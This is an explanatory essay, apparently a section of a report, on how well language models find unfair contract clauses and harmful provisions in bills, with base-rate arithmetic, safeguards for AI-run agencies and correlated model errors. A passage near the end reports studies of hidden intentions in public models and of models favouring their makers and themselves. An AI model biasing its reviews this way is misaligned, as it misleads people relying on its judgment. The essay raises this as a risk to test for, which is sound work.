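Researchers need to find a clause worth asking about before they can run a survey. In *CLAUDETTE*, Lippi, Palka and colleagues (2018) built an early tool for finding potentially unfair clauses in online contracts. They labelled eight kinds of clause, including forced arbitration and a company's right to change the terms unilaterally, in 50 contracts containing 12,011 sentences. They trained several programs on these labels. The most accurate version combined five programs and flagged a sentence if at least three of them flagged it.

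About 83% of the program's flags were correct (its precision), and it found 80% of the potentially unfair clauses (its recall). Many of the phrases that helped identify these clauses were simple, such as "sole discretion" and "any time". But a program that judges each sentence separately will miss an exception in a later paragraph that makes a seemingly unfair clause fair.

*Text to Trust* (Juttu, Singireddy and colleagues, 2025) tested five OpenAI models on clauses from the same collection, without training them for the task. The models found about 90% of the unfair clauses, but fewer than half of the clauses they flagged were unfair.

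BERT, an older and much smaller model that the researchers did train, scored 89% on both measures. However, its reported accuracy implies that about half the clauses in its test were unfair, compared with 11% in the full collection. If it made mistakes at the same rates on the full collection, only about half the clauses it flagged would actually be unfair.

Language models also miss information in privacy policies. *A Systematic Evaluation of Traditional Privacy Policy Analysis Tools Against LLMs* (Aryal, Saha and colleagues, 2026) compared GPT-5.2 and Gemini 2.5 Pro with older software on ten policies from popular apps. One older program reported five contradictions, all false alarms, while the language models found many more. On policies that experts had labelled, the models still missed about 29% of the labels for data that companies collected or shared.

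| Test | Flags that were right | Targets found |
|---|---|---|
| Lippi and colleagues: potentially unfair clauses | 83% | 80% |
| Juttu and colleagues: unfair clauses, models without special training | 29–43% | 89–92% |
| Aryal and colleagues: data a company collects itself | 82% | 71% |
| Aryal and colleagues: data shared with others | 91% | 71% |

Commercial contracts have proved difficult too. *ContractEval* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested 19 models on finding the clauses that answered 4,128 questions about 102 contracts. The best score on a measure combining precision and recall was 0.64 out of 1. GPT-4.1 wrongly reported no relevant clause 7% of the time, compared with 1% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. But Gemini's overall score was lower, which implies that it picked out irrelevant text more often. The models did worse on rare and long clauses, and the harmful part of a bundle could easily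 be both.

Much newer models can still overlook problems. *XLaw-JP-27B* (2026) describes a test in which models read one clause of a Japanese contract, listed the risks for their client and suggested better wording. Claude Opus 5.5 covered 48% of the points on checklists based on official commentary. A smaller model specialised in Japanese law covered about half as many, and did worst on clauses that disadvantaged the client. These scores are rough, because Opus graded the answers, including its own, and some of the missed points may have been minor.

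### Riders in bills

No published figure seems to exist for how accurately language models find riders in bills, though several tools do related work. In *Measuring the Policy Content of Congressional and American State Legislation*, Dee and Garlick used a language model to produce 1.687 million estimates of the main subject of documents from Congress and the state legislatures. A similar model could label each section of a bill and flag any that didn't match the rest. It might find an audit exemption in a flood relief bill, but it would probably miss a section ending appeals in a benefits bill, because that section would also be about benefits.

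Maryland's Legi-Assist system looks for the effects of a bill as well as its subject. The state's legislature considers nearly 2,000 bills a session, and the system uses language models to read the new ones each night and tell more than 120 agencies which of them matter to their work. According to Apolitical's *Legi-Assist*, the system can find duties that official summaries leave out. Staff had to build it to ignore crossed-out text, which AI tools often treat as current law. They ran it on more than 1,800 bills but judged its accuracy on a few they already knew well, and Apolitical reports no error rate.

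Other software helps people get provisions past the Byrd Rule, the US Senate's limit on unrelated provisions in budget bills. In January 2026 a group of conservative House Republicans released a budget plan prepared with a tool nicknamed the "Byrd Bot", according to Bloomberg Government's *House Conservatives Use 'Byrd Bot' AI Tool to Craft Budget Plan* (2026). Deseret News (2026) reports that its developers trained it on thousands of documents about the rule, aiming to predict what the Senate parliamentarian, who applies the rule, will reject.

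Changing a provision's form can be enough to satisfy the parliamentarian. Inside Global Tech reports that the 2025 moratorium on state AI laws passed the Byrd Rule after senators made it a condition of federal funding. Removing the moratorium took a separate vote. A tool like the Byrd Bot could help drafters find such changes more quickly.

### Why most warnings may be wrong

Even an accurate detector produces mostly false alarms when harmful provisions are rare. Suppose a bill has 1,000 provisions, 10 of them harmful, and a detector flags 90% of the harmful provisions and 5% of the harmless ones. It will flag 9 harmful provisions and about 50 harmless ones, so only about 15% of its flags will be correct.

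Such a detector is still useful to a lawyer, who can read 59 provisions instead of 1,000 and miss only one of the harmful ones. But a news report that called all 59 attacks on democracy would be mostly wrong. Cutting the false alarm rate from 5% to 1% would make about 48% of the flags correct.

Precision also improves when harmful provisions are more common. In the study of company ballots, at most 4% of the proposals combined a gain in shareholders' rights with a loss. At that rate, about 43% of the original detector's flags would be correct.

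A second detector could check the provisions flagged by the first. If it had the same error rates and its errors were independent of the first detector's, it would confirm about 8 of the 9 harmful provisions and only 2 or 3 of the 50 harmless ones, so roughly three-quarters of the remaining flags would be correct. If it tended to make the same errors as the first, it would remove far fewer false alarms.

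### Scattered clauses and biased detectors

A government can avoid a detector that checks one bill at a time by splitting a bundle across several bills. One law might create an AI-run agency, a second might declare its decisions "final", and a third might close the appeals tribunal to save money. The three laws aren't strictly a bundle, because voters could in principle reject any one of them separately, but together they would have the same effect as a bundle.

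Researchers can already trace shared text between bills. The Affordable Care Act, the 900-page American health law of 2010, began as a seven-page bill about mortgage help for service personnel. *Machine learning improves our understanding of how laws are made*, published by LegBranch, describes a comparison that found hundreds of connections between sections of the final law and other bills. The civil liberties group ACLU (2026) compared texts to see how AI bills reuse language from model bills, including one associated with the software company Workday.

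Simple text matching can miss the same idea in different words, so *Learning Bill Similarity with Annotated and Augmented Corpora of Bills* (2021) trained language models to compare bills subsection by subsection. But the three laws on the benefits agency wouldn't contain the same idea, so to connect them, a tool would have to work out what the law would be once all three passed, then check whether someone wrongly refused a payment could still challenge the refusal.

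The detector may also belong to someone with an interest in the result, such as the government that wrote the bill or an AI company that would benefit from it. *Unknown Unknowns* (2026) describes ten kinds of hidden intention that can shape a model's answers and finds examples of all ten in publicly available models.

The evidence on whether models favour their makers is mixed. *Value Leakage* (2026) asked models how likely language models were to lead to human-level AI by 2035, and varied the AI company tagged in a social media post on the subject. Claude Opus 4.7's estimate was about 3.2% higher when the post tagged its maker, Anthropic. GPT-5.5 didn't favour OpenAI, and Gemini 3.1 Pro's estimate was about 3.9% lower when the post tagged Google. These effects are small, and forecasting is very different from reviewing a bill.

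*Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models* (2025) found that models strongly favour options associated with themselves. They still did so about 65% of the time after an attempt to correct this bias. Users can reduce the risk of such bias in a detector by testing it on old bills whose effects they already know, including some that would have benefited the detector's owner.

### Safeguards for AI-run bodies

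Separate decisions have the best evidence behind them, mainly from company ballots and the Senate's vote on the moratorium. The record of single-subject rules is less clear, and they have led to thousands of court decisions, according to *The Single-Subject Rule*, so an AI-run agency would need something quicker. One option is to forbid the agency to attach any condition to a payment unless the legislature has approved that condition in its own vote. This would also stop the agency from inventing new bundles for individual claimants.

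Waiting periods are as old as the Roman ban on mixed bills, but nobody seems to have directly tested whether they stop harmful bundles. The persuasion experiments offer some indirect support, since much of the effect of talking to a chatbot disappeared within a month. A wait would matter more for an AI-run body than for a legislature, because software can change its rules overnight. If every change had to wait 60 days, auditors could first run the new version on past claims to see who would lose money.

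Evidence on expiry dates, or "sunset clauses", is thin and mostly concerns other uses. Bar-Siman-Tov (2017), in *New Study Explores Relationship Between Temporary (Sunset) Legislation, Better Regulation*, noted that there were few empirical studies. Underhill and Ayres (2022), in *An Experimental Test of Sunset Clauses*, found no earlier experiment on whether adding an expiry date changes people's support for a law. If an expiry date does raise support, a government could use one to make the harmful part of a bundle more acceptable, then routinely renew that part.

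The Westminster Foundation for Democracy (2022) found that expiry dates often fail to end emergency laws, and that their success depends on proper reviews. Archbridge Institute's *The Economic Effects of Sunset Laws*, which summarises a study of American states, similarly concludes that expiry dates work best when legislators might really let a law lapse and must actively choose to renew it. The study measured economic effects, so it doesn't show that expiry dates protect rights.

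Which part of the law expires also matters. If the whole benefits law lapsed after two years, claimants would return to ten-week waits, the kind of bad fallback that Romer and Rosenthal warned about. A better law would make fast payments permanent and restore appeals automatically after two years unless the legislature voted otherwise.

Keeping the right to appeal to a human deals with the harm most directly, because it preserves the check that the bundle would remove. The case for it rests more on reasoning and long legal practice than on experiments with AI-run agencies. The appeal only works if the reviewer can see the evidence and overrule the system without losing her job. She also needs enough time, since a reviewer with three minutes per case will probably approve whatever the system decided.

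Appeals reveal errors only in the cases of people who know they can appeal and have the energy to do so. The agency could get a less biased estimate of its error rate by having independent staff re-decide a random sample of claims. In a sample of 2,000, an error rate of 1% would produce about 20 mistakes and a rate of 5% about 100, a difference much too large to be due to chance.

Asking AI advisers from rival providers helps less than one might expect, because their models tend to make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that when two models both got a question wrong on one set of tests, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. More accurate models had more errors in common. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) also found that GPT-4.1 and Claude models shared some confident errors, though its comparison covered only 46 questions.

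*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions and found an average correlation of 0.77 between their errors. If three advisers have equally large errors with this correlation, averaging their answers reduces the expected squared error by only 15% below that of a single adviser, compared with 67% if their errors were independent.

For human forecasters, the same paper gives a typical correlation of 0.1 to 0.3. At 0.2, three people would be equivalent to about 2.1 independent advisers. Finding a harmful clause is a different task from forecasting, and newer models may differ more from one another. But if a similar pattern holds, someone who has already asked one model about a bill would probably learn more from a person who has read it than from a second model.
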